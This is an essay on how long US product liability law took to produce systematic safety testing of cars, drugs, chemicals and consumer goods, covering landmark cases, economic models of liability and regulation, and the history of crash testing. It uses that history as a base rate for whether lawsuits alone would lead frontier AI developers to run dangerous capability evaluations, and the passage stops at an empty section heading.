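# How long liability took to produce safety testing in cars, drugs and consumer products, and what this suggests for frontier AI

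## What would it mean for liability to produce safety testing?

Product liability is the legal responsibility of makers and sellers for injuries caused by defective products. In the United States, courts developed most of this law case by case. One argument for it is that companies that have to pay for injuries will look for dangers before they sell a product, so lawsuits lead to safety testing as well as compensation.

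The history of the car does not fit that argument well. In March 1916 New York's highest court let Donald MacPherson recover damages from the Buick Motor Company, although he had bought his car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick. Congress ordered federal safety standards for cars in 1966. By then injured drivers had been able to sue manufacturers for fifty years, at least in New York, and crash testing was still not routine. Either lawsuits do little to bring about testing, or 1916 is the wrong year to start counting from. The implications for artificial intelligence depend a good deal on which of these is true.

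### The legal terms

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. Many torts require the injured person to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant has to pay even without that proof. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, a newsletter essay on the history of American liability law, gives the example of a dog owner who has to pay when his dog slips through a fence and damages a neighbor's car, however well he built the fence.

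To sue, people hurt by products once also needed privity, a direct contract with the defendant. Product liability began as liability for breach of warranty, as the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Thomas v. Winchester, 1852* recounts, and only a party to the contract could sue for the breach. Time's *Liability*, a magazine article from the 1960s, gives the example of a toy that explodes in a child's face. The father could sue the toy store for breach of warranty, but not the manufacturer, with which he had no contract.

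What counts as a defect also matters. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one unit that departs from the specification, such as a cracked wheel. A design defect is a danger in the design itself, so every unit has it. *Approaches to Product Liability Risk in the U.S. Automotive Industry* (Babcock, 1994) adds failure to warn of a hazard as a third ground for suing a carmaker. Babcock, a lawyer at General Motors, thought the law on manufacturing defects was well settled and the law on design was the most controversial part of the field, because a jury that finds one car's design defective implies that every other car with that design is defective too.

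Liability makes companies pay after harm, whereas regulation imposes duties beforehand, and a regulator can include a test among them. Babcock complained that design suits give engineers nothing to work from. He imagined a series of trials over the fuel tank of a single car model. One plaintiff says the tank belonged on the left side, another says the right, and a third says either. Juries accept each claim in one trial and reject it in another, without giving reasons. The verdicts also arrive years after the design work has ended. He concluded that such suits influence engineers at the design stage far less than federal standards do. Babcock's employer was a frequent defendant, and his point applies better to juries than to appellate judges, who do explain their decisions. In the 1916 Buick opinion, for example, the court said explicitly that a carmaker had to test its wheels.

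### From privity to strict liability, 1852 to 1965

The first exception to the privity rule concerned a medicine. A New York dealer named Winchester sold a jar of belladonna, a poison, labeled as dandelion, a harmless remedy. The jar passed through two druggists before a dose reached Mary Ann Thomas, who became dangerously ill but recovered. She had no contract with Winchester, but in *Thomas v Winchester*, in July 1852, Chief Judge Ruggles of the New York Court of Appeals upheld her right to damages from him because a falsely labeled poison puts human life in "imminent danger". Ruggles kept the general rule. Under it, a person who hired a wagon that overturned had no claim against the builder if the builder had sold it to someone else, even if the builder's gross carelessness caused the accident.

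Sixty-four years later, *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* dealt with a car instead of a wagon. The wooden spokes of a wheel had crumbled at about eight miles an hour, and MacPherson was thrown out. Cardozo (1916) held that the duty of care did not depend on contract. A manufacturer has to make a product carefully if it is reasonably certain to endanger life when negligently made, and if the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again. Buick had bought the wheel from a supplier, and there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have exposed the bad wood. The dissenting judge objected that the supplier had furnished 80,000 wheels with no earlier case of defective wood, and that Buick had relied on it for all the necessary tests. Cardozo answered that a manufacturer may not sell a finished car without putting the parts through "ordinary and simple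 tests".

The Buick ruling comes as close as any in this line of cases to ordering a manufacturer to test, but it only required Buick to check parts for hidden faults. It did not require Buick to find out what would happen to the occupants of a car without defects when it hit a wall. The ruling also did not bind courts outside New York, and Cardozo's opinion cited contrary decisions, including a federal ruling in favor of Cadillac.

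The next step came from California in 1944. A bottle of Coca-Cola had burst in the hand of a waitress, Gladys Escola, who could not point to any careless act by the bottler. *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (Gibson, 1944) upheld her award under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that would not ordinarily happen without it. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but argued in a separate opinion that negligence should no longer be the test. He reasoned that the manufacturer can foresee some hazards and guard against them, and can insure against the rest and spread the cost over its customers, while the injured person can do neither. He also said that a jury free to infer negligence despite the bottler's evidence was already close to applying strict liability while calling it negligence.

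Traynor's view took nineteen years to become law in California, and New Jersey reached a similar result first through warranty law. Helen Henningsen's new Plymouth had 468 miles on it when she heard something crack, the steering wheel spun in her hands and the car hit a brick wall. The front of the car was too badly damaged for anyone to identify the faulty part, and the trial judge dismissed her negligence claims for lack of proof. Francis (1960), in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc*, held that a new car comes with an implied promise of reasonable fitness that protects its final purchaser, whether or not the purchaser had a contract with the manufacturer. The carmakers' trade association had drafted a uniform warranty that offered only to replace defective parts, for 90 days or 4,000 miles, and disclaimed all other liability. The court struck down that disclaimer as contrary to public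 policy and, according to Odgers's summary in *Sales*, extended the protection to the buyer's family and anyone else using the car with the buyer's consent.

Traynor (1963), in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.*, then dropped the language of warranty. William Greenman was turning a piece of wood on a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, when it flew out and struck his forehead. His experts said that inadequate set screws let the machine work loose under normal vibration, and that better fastenings would have prevented the accident. Traynor, now writing for the whole court, held that a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort when it markets a product, knowing that buyers will not inspect it for defects, and a defect injures someone. He said the purpose was to make manufacturers bear the cost of injuries, and did not mention testing.

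In 1965, according to Cantu's *Reflections on Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute put the rule into a form that other courts could borrow. The Institute is a private body of lawyers and judges, and its Restatements guide judges but have no force until a court adopts them. Under section 402A, the seller of a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user is liable even if it has exercised "all possible care" and has no contract with the injured person. A careful testing program is therefore no defense in itself and helps the seller only by preventing injuries. The vast majority of states have since adopted the section, according to CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*.

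The last stretch of this history went much faster than the first, so extrapolating from the slow decades can mislead. Dickerson, who had surveyed the cases of the 1950s, concluded in May 1960 that the privity requirement would last a long time unless the trend against it sharply accelerated. The New Jersey court decided Henningsen that same month, and he soon reported that the acceleration had come. *Strict Products Liability and the Automobile Industry* (1968) counted 59 articles on products liability in legal periodicals in the twelve months from September 1965.

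Whether strict liability was ever meant to cover designs is disputed. The legal historian George Priest, whose work Pushaw discusses, argues that the drafters of section 402A intended only to ease recovery for manufacturing defects. For some decades, courts applied it to designs as well. Then in 1998, as Hyperdimensional notes, the Institute's Third Restatement moved design cases to a test that weighs risk against utility and looks more like negligence. This matters for AI because the copies of a model are identical, so a dangerous capability in one copy is in all of them. That makes it resemble a design defect far more than a manufacturing defect such as a bad wheel.

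### What counts as systematic testing

Manufacturers have always tried out their products in some fashion, so the claim that liability "led to testing" is almost impossible to refute until somebody says what testing is. Here systematic safety testing means testing that has four marks:

- it follows a repeatable protocol, so that a second tester would get much the same result;
- it takes place before the product goes on sale;
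- it covers nearly all new products in the industry;
- failure has consequences, whether the product changes, stays off the market or loses its insurance or its buyers.

The definition does not specify who must demand the test. A trade association, an insurer or a government could do so. If the definition counted only tests demanded by governments, it would be useless for judging whether liability produces safety testing.

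The bottle testing described in Escola is a borderline example. An engineer from the company that made the bottles testified that it took a sample from each mold every three hours, about one bottle in 600, and held it for a minute at 450 pounds per square inch, roughly nine times the normal pressure or more. The glass container makers' association recommended the method, and Gibson described it as commonly used. The test was therefore a repeatable protocol, applied before sale and apparently across much of the industry. However, bottlers did not repeat it on used bottles before refilling them, and the opinion does not record what the factory did with a batch whose sample burst. Gibson cited well over a dozen earlier decisions on bursting bottles, so the industry had certainly faced lawsuits. But a bottle that breaks on the production line or in a truck also costs money, and nothing in the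 case shows whether lawsuits or these losses prompted the test.

The definition excludes occasional tests, which a firm runs only when it is worried about a part, and design changes that nobody tested. Nader (1965), in *Automobile Design*, describes a suit against Ford by a seventeen-year-old girl who was thrown onto the gear shift lever of a 1949 model in a collision. The lever pierced her spinal cord. Her lawyers showed that the protective knob on the 1951 model was twice as thick. Ford may have made its cars safer with that knob, but Nader's account doesn't connect the change with a test. Counting every such improvement as testing would overstate how much testing liability produced, though these improvements do matter to the separate question of how much liability improves safety.

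### The question about AI, and where to start the clock

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether such a model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make weapons or attacking computer networks. Developers adopted these evaluations under voluntary commitments and with help from government institutes, before any court had made them pay for such harms. The question is therefore when lawsuits would have led developers to test for dangerous capabilities if the commitments and institutes had not existed, and which dangers they would have tested for.

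Liability might produce thorough testing for harms to identifiable people who can sue, and none for a catastrophe that would leave the developer unable to pay. Hyperdimensional argues that the case for AI liability repeats the mid-century promise that liability would set off a "race to the top" in safety, and that this earlier experiment failed. Its evidence is mostly about costs, such as insurance crises and vaccine makers leaving the market, and it concedes that the evidence on lives saved is mixed. Liability could have imposed those costs and still produced a good deal of testing.

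One way to estimate how long liability might take to produce safety testing in AI is to start from a base rate, which is how often or how fast something happened in comparable past cases. If other industries typically took forty years to get from the first lawsuits to systematic testing, forty years would be the first guess for AI, to be adjusted for whatever makes AI different. The estimate depends heavily on which year is counted as the start, and for cars there are several candidates.

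Liability had fifty years before Congress acted if we count from 1916. That probably overstates the time, because other states followed New York at their own pace, and Francis noted that as late as 1953 a federal appeals court allowed a warranty disclaimer to defeat even a negligence claim. Counting from Henningsen gives six years, and from Greenman three. But these later dates can understate the time, since Traynor had already seen in 1944 how little separated a generous negligence rule from strict liability.

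A better starting point for comparison is when people actually began to sue over the danger that the test would measure. A crash test measures crashworthiness, which is how well a vehicle protects its occupants in a crash. Nader complained in January 1965 that the legal doctrine was ready but the case law on car design had not followed, because trial lawyers blamed the driver and did not know where to find the engineering evidence. He could cite a few design cases, one as early as 1930, and the girl's verdict against Ford in 1963. Babcock dates regular exposure to crashworthiness suits to the early 1970s. By that measure there was no wait, because the federal statute came before regular lawsuits, and the car industry therefore offers little evidence of what lawsuits alone would have achieved.

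The same ambiguity applies to AI. American tort law already covers software developers without a new statute, as Hyperdimensional points out. The starting date for liability could therefore be the first commercial release of a general-purpose model, or it could be much later, when injured people first begin to win damages for the kind of harm that a dangerous capability evaluation is meant to detect.

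## How can a lawsuit lead a manufacturer to test, and where does the process break down?

Several things have to happen before liability for a kind of harm leads a manufacturer to test for it. A victim has to connect the injury with a product, a lawyer has to take the case, and a jury has to believe the evidence. Then managers and engineers at the manufacturer have to conclude that a test is the right response. The process can stop at any of these points, even where the law favors the victim.

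Economic theory mostly skips the steps between an injury and the firm's budget. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* explains that if damages equal the harm, the firm bears the full cost of the injuries. *Products Liability* (Geistfeld 1997), a survey of the economic literature, states that a fully liable seller spends on safety, which can include testing, until the last dollar spent reduces expected injury costs by one dollar. Full liability is a demanding assumption, and each of those steps makes it less realistic.

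### From the injury to the test

The victim first has to realize that the product caused the injury. That is easy when a wheel collapses but hard when a cancer appears decades after exposure to a chemical. Small increases in risk are also hard to notice. In Geistfeld's example, an unsafe product doubles the risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and consumers could take a long time to discover this from their own experience.

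Most people who get hurt never make a claim. *Accidental Injury Compensation in the United States* (Hensler, Marquis and colleagues, 1991), a study for the RAND Corporation, found that only 19% of accident victims considered making one. Victims of motor-vehicle accidents claimed more often, because they were more likely to have serious injuries and to blame somebody else. Many of the other 81% presumably had nobody to blame, so the figure doesn't measure how many valid claims are never made.

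Data from medicine give a closer measure of how few victims may recover compensation even when somebody was at fault. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* (Rose-Ackerman, 1994) cites Patricia Danzon's finding that at most one in ten patients injured by negligent care in California hospitals in 1974 filed a claim. Of those claims, 40% led to payment, so at most 4% of the injured patients received anything. The figure may not apply to buyers of products such as lathes, since patients can easily mistake a bad medical outcome for the course of their illness.

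A victim who wants to sue then needs a lawyer. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the award, so they have little reason to take a case with small damages and expensive experts. Rose-Ackerman notes that when a product harms many people slightly, none of them has much incentive to sue alone, and class actions do not always solve the problem.

In court, the plaintiff has to prove that the product was defective and that it more likely than not caused the injury. A settlement avoids the need for this proof, but engineers learn less from it because the firm can pay without anyone establishing what was wrong with the product.

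Insurance may also shield the manufacturer from the cost of a lawsuit. In 1977, a federal task force cited by Geistfeld reported that liability insurance premiums rarely reflected how risky a manufacturer's products were. If a firm's premium stays the same whether or not it tests, testing saves it little on the claims its insurance covers.

Finally, information from the lawsuit has to reach someone who can act on it. Morrow (1994) agrees with Babcock that the liability system gives engineers no guidance on how to make a product safe. Morrow's essay, *Technology Issues and Product Liability*, written for the National Academy of Engineering, credits this point to Eads and Reuter's research on manufacturers. Responsibility within a firm is also divided, because a typical design goes through many stages of review and each engineer handles only part of it.

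Engineers who do get the message may respond with something other than a test. Morrow describes "defensive design" as including testing, formal analysis, review by a team of specialists and working through the worst case on paper. A firm can also thicken a part, add a guard, print a warning or drop the product, any of which may reduce accidents without a test.

### When a test pays for the firm

A firm that looks only at its liability will pay for a test if the test costs less than the damages it can expect to avoid:

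cost of test < chance of a defect × number of injuries × loss per injury × share of losses that victims recover

Suppose a new product has a 50% chance of containing a dangerous defect. The defect would cause 200 injuries of $50,000 each, or $10 million in all, and a $1 million test would find it before the product goes on sale. The test prevents $5 million of expected harm, five times what it costs. But if only 5% of the victims recover damages, the test saves the firm just $250,000 in expected damages. The firm would lose $750,000 by running a test that society should want.

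If the firm pays damages immediately and everything else is unchanged, it breaks even on the test when 20% of victims recover damages. Damages due years later matter less to a firm setting its budget today, because it can invest the money in the meantime. The table shows what the test is worth to the firm at an interest rate of 7% a year.

| Share of victims who recover | Paid at once | Paid after 10 years | Paid after 20 years |
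|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $250,000 | $127,000 | $65,000 |
| 20% | $1,000,000 | $508,000 | $258,000 |
| 50% | $2,500,000 | $1,271,000 | $646,000 |
| 100% | $5,000,000 | $2,542,000 | $1,292,000 |

A ten-year delay in payment roughly halves the test's value to the firm, so about 39% of victims would have to recover damages before the firm would run it. With a twenty-year delay, the share is 77%. Beyond about 24 years, the test costs the firm more than it saves, even if every victim recovers in full. Slow courts don't reduce the harm, since the injuries may come long before the payments. But if the injuries themselves come late, as with cancer, anyone who discounts future harm would also value the test less for society.

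The example also leaves out the cost of fixing the defect. At a 5% recovery rate, selling a defective product would cost the firm $500,000 in damages. If a redesign cost more than that, a firm that cared only about damages would sell the product unchanged, so the test would be worth nothing to it.

Other omissions make the example too pessimistic. It leaves out the firm's own legal fees and the customers the firm may lose. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that market forces often push firms toward safety without liability, so the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of products. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) describes an idealized model in which buyers can see how much care the firm has taken. Buyers subtract their expected losses from what they are willing to pay, so a dangerous design already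 lowers the price the firm can charge. Strict liability then makes the firm take more care only because fewer accidents mean smaller legal bills.

Real buyers rarely know this much. Geistfeld points out that people who cannot tell a safer product from a riskier one will not pay extra for it, so the firm gets no return on the added safety. Reputation helps only with dangers that buyers eventually notice. Market pressure therefore tends to be weakest for hidden or delayed harms, which are also the hardest for victims to prove in court.

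### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

If lawsuits make a firm pay too little of the cost of the harm it causes, a government can order the test instead. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a suit, and what each method costs to run.

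People who create a risk usually know more about it than a regulator does, which is a reason to prefer liability. In an example of Shavell's, a man cuts down a tree in his backyard and it hits the neighbor's garage. A regulator could hardly know how dangerous that particular tree was, but the man could. Regulators may know more when assessing a risk takes special expertise, as it does for many health and environmental risks.

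The case for regulation is stronger when a firm could not pay the damages a court would award. Such a firm, called judgment-proof, has no reason to worry about losses beyond its assets. Suppose that all 200 victims in the example would recover in full, but the firm has only $1.5 million. It can lose no more than that, and only if the defect is present, so the test is worth at most $750,000 to it and it will not spend the $1 million the test costs. Shavell had larger cases in mind, such as nuclear accidents, dam collapses and the mass use of drugs with harmful side effects, where the harm could exceed the assets of even a large firm.

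The case for regulation is also stronger when manufacturers are likely to avoid being sued. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, may discover it only many years later, or may each lose too little to make a claim worthwhile. The 5% recovery rate in the example is a severe case of this problem.

Liability costs less to administer than regulation because courts act only after somebody gets hurt, while a regulator has to inspect everyone. Rose-Ackerman therefore prefers tort law for very unlikely events. This advantage shrinks once lawsuits are common. According to the GAO, the audit office of Congress, insurers have complained about the time and money it takes to resolve product claims in court.

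Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the first three considerations into a formal model. A firm spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society wants the smallest total of care and expected harm, *x + p(x)h*. The firm has assets *y* and faces a suit with probability *q*, so it chooses *x* to minimize

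*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. If *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*, the firm takes too little care. The regulator has a different problem. It cannot see each firm's *h*, so it has to set one standard for everybody, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

In Shavell's numerical example, a firm's accident could do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The best uniform standard requires every firm to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than this standard when firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, or $70,000 and a 65% chance. Regulation does better when they have $60,000 and a 50% chance. In the first two cases, the best policy combines liability with a lower standard, of $70 and $76 respectively, because many firms exceed the minimum for fear of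 suits. In the third, liability adds nothing. The numbers are invented and the exact thresholds mean little, but a 5% chance of paying is far below any Shavell tried.

The model fits testing less well than it fits care in general. Shavell's basic version assumes that firms already know the risks they create, so they would have no need to test. He relaxes this in an extension where the regulator knows something about the danger that firms do not. But nobody may know the risks of a new product, and then the choice between liability and regulation depends on who has a reason to find out. A regulator also needs less information to require a test than to set a design standard, because it only has to know which test would show how dangerous a product is, not how dangerous each product is.

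### The incentive not to know

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that for some products liability penalizes testing rather than just failing to reward it. A person who blames a chemical for a disease needs scientific research to show that the chemical can cause it. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research, and if it does none, probably nobody else will and the suit will fail. If it runs a study and finds a danger, the plaintiff's lawyers can obtain the results and use them to prove causation and to argue that the firm knew of the danger. Plaintiffs in the Ford Pinto case, for example, used Ford's crash tests against the company.

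This effect can be strong enough to make a firm refuse even a free test. Suppose the product in the worked example is already on sale, so that a test would prevent only 100 of the 200 injuries, and that the test report would raise the other 100 victims' recovery rate from 5% to 15%. If the defect exists, the firm pays $500,000 without the test and $750,000 with it. Before sale, a firm that finds a defect in time can fix it, so no victims are left to use the report in court. The penalty for testing therefore applies mostly to products already on the market and to dangers that the firm would find but not completely remove.

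Wagner notes that courts offer a firm no reliable immunity, even after an exemplary testing program. Morrow describes the same worry among engineers, who normally write down the reasons for their decisions and know that a plaintiff's lawyer may read what they write.

Wagner's evidence comes from a 1984 National Research Council review, which found enough information for at least a partial health assessment of 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, but only about 10% of unregulated chemicals in commerce. Federal law required testing of pesticides and drugs, but makers of all three groups could be sued. The comparison strongly suggests that liability alone did not produce much testing of chemicals. It is weaker evidence that liability discouraged testing, because firms that expected no suits and no benefit from testing would have left the same gaps. Some of the missing knowledge was also impractical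 to obtain. For example, showing with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million would take six million rodents, half of them as controls.

Regulation can also give firms a reason not to test. In the 1990s a manufacturer that reported a danger to the Environmental Protection Agency could expect a demand for more tests or a long proceeding over restrictions, whereas one that had never tested had nothing to report. Wagner's *Commons Ignorance* (2004) extends this criticism to environmental law in general. Lin's *Deciphering the chemical soup* calls the failure to test a rational response to markets, tort rules and regulation together, and proposes using public nuisance law to compel testing. A regulator avoids the problem if it requires every firm to test before sale, because then no firm gains by staying ignorant.

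### Negligent failure to test, and the threat of suits

However, ignorance does not always protect a manufacturer, because failure to test can itself be negligent. The Buick decision of 1916 applied this principle to car wheels. A plaintiff can argue that a reasonable manufacturer would have run the test and found the danger. If the court accepts this, the lack of test records counts against the firm.

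Lawsuits encourage testing best when the cause of an injury is obvious. If a wheel breaks and the car crashes, the plaintiff can show what caused the crash without the test that the manufacturer skipped. If a chemical is suspected of causing a cancer, the plaintiff has to prove causation first, and the study that the firm never ran may be the only way to do it. Wagner thinks firms may not have this incentive to avoid testing when harm appears immediately after exposure, or when a very rare disease is associated with a single substance.

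Wagner and Shavell disagree about strict liability. By Wagner's account, Shavell argued in 1992 that it leads firms to gather the right amount of information about risk, since they will have to pay for the harm whether or not they foresaw it. Wagner objects that he assumes victims can get the evidence elsewhere. Both arguments are sound given their assumptions, but which one applies depends on the product, and strict liability should encourage testing of ladders much more than testing of solvents.

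The other reply is that firms do not wait for a judgment. In Shavell's model, the firm decides how careful to be before any accident, based on what a suit might cost. A manufacturer can also learn from a competitor's lawsuit, or from a lawyer who warns that a court is about to change the law. The years between the first injury and the first verdict then need not delay testing.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. In a draft study that Rose-Ackerman mentions, David Weil found that most custom woodworking firms complied with federal workplace safety standards although the government barely enforced them. He speculated that they feared higher damages or insurance costs if a worker got hurt while they were breaking a standard. Those firms had written standards to follow. A manufacturer that faces only the general threat of a suit has to work out which dangers a plaintiff could prove,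 and it has little reason to test for the others.

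## How did crash testing of cars become routine?

American carmakers were crashing cars on purpose by the 1930s, but only rarely, and nothing obliged them to act on the results. Crash tests of nearly every new model began with federal standards that took effect in January 1968. In March of that year a federal appeals court ruled that carmakers had to take reasonable care to protect people in a crash. Regulation and liability grew together from then on, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. The years before 1968 are more informative, because carmakers did some testing while facing almost no liability for poor protection in a crash.

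### Crash tests before any law required them

General Motors' *20 facts about Milford Proving Ground, GM's century-old test site* (2024) dates the first rollover tests at the company's Michigan test site to 1934. *How Did Car Safety Crash Tests Originate?*, an article on the car-news site The News Wheel, places the company's first barrier test, in which a car runs into a fixed obstacle, there in the same year. That date is less certain because the company's own list of milestones doesn't mention a barrier test.

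Ford started twenty years later. According to Ford's *Crash Barrier Building Facts* (2014), the company ran one car into another outdoors in 1954 and built a barrier in 1955. That September, it crashed two Fairlanes carrying early test dummies in front of guests at a safety forum (Ford, 2021). By 1964, when it rebuilt the barrier, Ford had reached test number 170, an average of about 17 a year, while selling well over a million cars annually. It ran its 10,000th test in 1995, having averaged more than 300 a year since 1964, and by 2014 it was running up to 800 a year.

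Both companies paid for their own tests, but much of the knowledge about surviving a crash came from aviation. Hugh De Haven survived a plane crash in the First World War and wanted to understand how. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of airbag regulation by a former insurance executive, quotes his 1942 conclusion that the body can briefly withstand 200 times the force of gravity if the force acts across it rather than along it. A vehicle could therefore save lives by holding people in place and spreading the force of the impact. De Haven later compared riding in an ordinary car to shipping fragile valuables loose in a container.

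The armed forces paid for De Haven's wartime research at Cornell University. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a report for the federal highway safety agency, describes how the work moved from planes to cars. In 1951 the insurer Liberty Mutual and a seat belt manufacturer asked Cornell to study how people got hurt in car crashes, and an Army medical office and a military research board sponsored a larger project from 1953. The researchers looked for patterns in detailed forms that police officers and doctors filled out on real accidents, and did not crash any cars themselves. Ford and Chrysler gave the project $600,000 between 1955 and 1957, half its budget. General Motors refused to contribute, even after the project's director appealed to the company's honorary chairman. Albaum reports that General Motors had joined by 1957, while Ronan reports that it joined only in 1958, through the industry's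 trade association.

The Air Force took an interest in car safety because it had found that road crashes were the leading cause of admission to its hospitals. John Stapp, one of its medical researchers, tested how much deceleration animals and human volunteers could survive, and the service used rocket sleds in such tests. It also hired the University of California and the University of Minnesota to run crash tests. The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, which was separate from De Haven's project, crashed cars as well. Liberty Mutual sponsored the laboratory's 1953 report, according to the Henry Ford museum's catalog entry *Automobile Crash Safety Research*.

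Neither Albaum nor Ronan lists lawsuits against carmakers among the motives for this research, and there were hardly any that could have prompted it. Nader (1958), in *The American Automobile Designed for Death?*, looked for a reported case in which someone had sued a manufacturer because the inside of a car had injured him in a crash that another driver caused, and found none. Some claims may have been settled without a published record, and a cautious company could have worried about future suits. But De Haven, Stapp and the California engineers did not face liability for the design of cars, and their sponsors' reasons are on record.

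Ronan reports only one legal argument from these years, and it was against a safety device. In 1955 the Automobile Manufacturers Association asked a committee of engineers, chaired by a General Motors representative, to study seat belts. The committee concluded that nobody knew whether belts protected people in major collisions or hurt them, and that offering them, even as an option, would not be "legally justifiable". Ford and Chrysler rejected the report, and the association never published it. Ronan attributes the conclusion to General Motors' hostility to belts, so the legal argument may have been a pretext. Still, it fits the pattern of firms seeing more legal risk in adding a device than in leaving it out.

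### Door latches and the 1956 Fords

Cornell's first report on cars, published in December 1954, estimated that being thrown out of the car more than doubled the risk of significant injury, and that one crash victim in five was hurt for this reason. This contradicted the common belief that it was safer to be thrown clear. The report suggested stronger door latches and seat belts. Manufacturers soon began to install safety latches, but seat belts remained optional for most buyers until the 1960s.

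The latches show that carmakers could improve crash protection without a statute or a verdict. They show little about crash testing, because the evidence for them came from accident reports. Latches were also cheap and invisible to buyers, whereas seat belts reminded them of accidents every time they got into the car.

Ford went further. Its safety engineer, Alex Haynes, had come from the aviation industry, and in 1951 he and a colleague started a research project on crash injuries. The company also compared 81 cars that had belts to 81 similar cars without them, matched by type and severity of accident, and found about 60% less injury with belts. Ford's 1956 models came standard with stronger latches, a steering wheel with a recessed hub and a safer mirror. Belts and padding were optional and cost $25 together. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to almost $22 million, and set aside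 a third of it to promote safety.

To win approval for the campaign, the executive Robert McNamara had to overcome objections from colleagues who thought talk of accidents would scare off customers. He argued, among other things, that the government would soon step in if the industry did not. In Ronan's account, he does not warn about lawsuits.

Ford dropped the safety theme within months, after Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales. Many in the industry concluded that safety does not sell, though the figures only weakly supported this. Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, a bad year for the whole industry, and one buyer in seven ordered seat belts, far more than Ford had expected. Chevrolet also had a restyled car that year and Ford did not. Nader later reported that General Motors executives had pressed Ford to stop. Whatever the reason, other carmakers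 had little incentive to repeat the experiment.

None of this testing was systematic in the sense used here. No carmaker had to test every new model, and a bad result had no set consequence, although some tests followed a protocol and some took place before sale. Buyers also had no protection against untested products. When the consumer organization Consumers Union put 39 brands of seat belt through tests that the Cornell laboratory had devised, two-thirds failed, including belts that General Motors divisions offered as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs.

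### What the courts asked of carmakers

For fifty years after the Buick decision of 1916, plaintiffs had very little success in extending a carmaker's duty beyond preventing faults that cause accidents, such as a bad wheel, to protecting people during a crash.

In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a man had died when another car hit his 1961 Chevrolet station wagon from the side. The Chevrolet had an X-shaped frame, with no rails along the sides of the passenger compartment, and his estate argued that side rails would have protected him. Hoenig and Werber (1971) note in *Automobile "Crashworthiness"* that the complaint alleged negligence in testing the car as well as in designing it. General Motors replied that it had no duty to design a car, or test the design, for being "bludgeoned" by outside forces. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit agreed, holding that the intended purpose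 of a car "does not include its participation in collisions", even though the manufacturer can foresee them. The court added that manufacturers can also foresee people driving into lakes, but nobody expects them to fit cars with pontoons. It said that any requirement to make cars safe in collisions would have to come from the legislature.

Only months before Congress acted, a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not require the largest carmaker to test for collisions. Commons (1967), in *Manufacturer's Liability for an "Uncrashworthy" Automobile*, reviewed the legal obstacles plaintiffs faced. Some courts excused manufacturers from guarding against obvious dangers, and the danger of a crash is obvious. Commons answered that the usual cases involved dangers a careful person could avoid, such as the blades of a farm machine, while a careful driver can still be hit by someone else. Manufacturers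 could also argue that collisions were not an intended use of a car, but Commons replied that courts had often held manufacturers liable for unintended uses they could reasonably foresee.

The Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit adopted much the same reasoning in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968). In a head-on collision, the steering shaft of a 1963 Corvair had allegedly shot backward and struck the driver in the head. General Motors again denied that it had any duty to make a car safe to crash in. The court observed that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some point in an accident that kills or injures somebody. It held that because manufacturers can expect so many crashes, they must take reasonable care that their designs do not expose people to unreasonable risk in a crash.

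Under Larsen, the manufacturer was liable only for the harm that the design added to what the crash would have done anyway. If a collision would have broken a driver's leg in any car and a badly designed steering shaft also fractured his skull, the manufacturer owes damages only for the skull fracture. *Resolution of "Crashworthiness" Design Claims* (Hoenig, 1981) explains that the plaintiff therefore has to prove what injuries a different design would have caused. This requires evidence about a crash that never took place. A crash test is one of the few ways to get that evidence, so the rule gives plaintiffs a reason to look for test results.

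Courts across the country remained divided after Larsen. Hoenig and Werber, who opposed liability for crashworthiness, listed decisions after 1966 from Mississippi, New Jersey, Ohio, Texas and Wisconsin that followed Evans. A New Jersey court dismissed a suit by two people burned when their Corvette's fuel tank exploded after another car hit them from behind. A Wisconsin court reasoned that anyone who buys a small Volkswagen knows how it will fare in a head-on collision.

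Federal courts decided many of the cases on whether carmakers had a duty to protect people in a collision, although they were only predicting how the courts of a given state would rule. In *Huff v. White Motor* (1977), which concerned a truck driver who died of burns after his fuel tank ruptured in a crash, the Seventh Circuit listed the decisions that had followed either *Evans* or *Larsen*. Hoenig counts 33 cases on the list, and federal courts had decided 14 of them. The Seventh Circuit also used *Huff* to abandon its own ruling in *Evans*, after eleven years in which a carmaker's duty had depended on where the victim sued.

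### How Congress came to act

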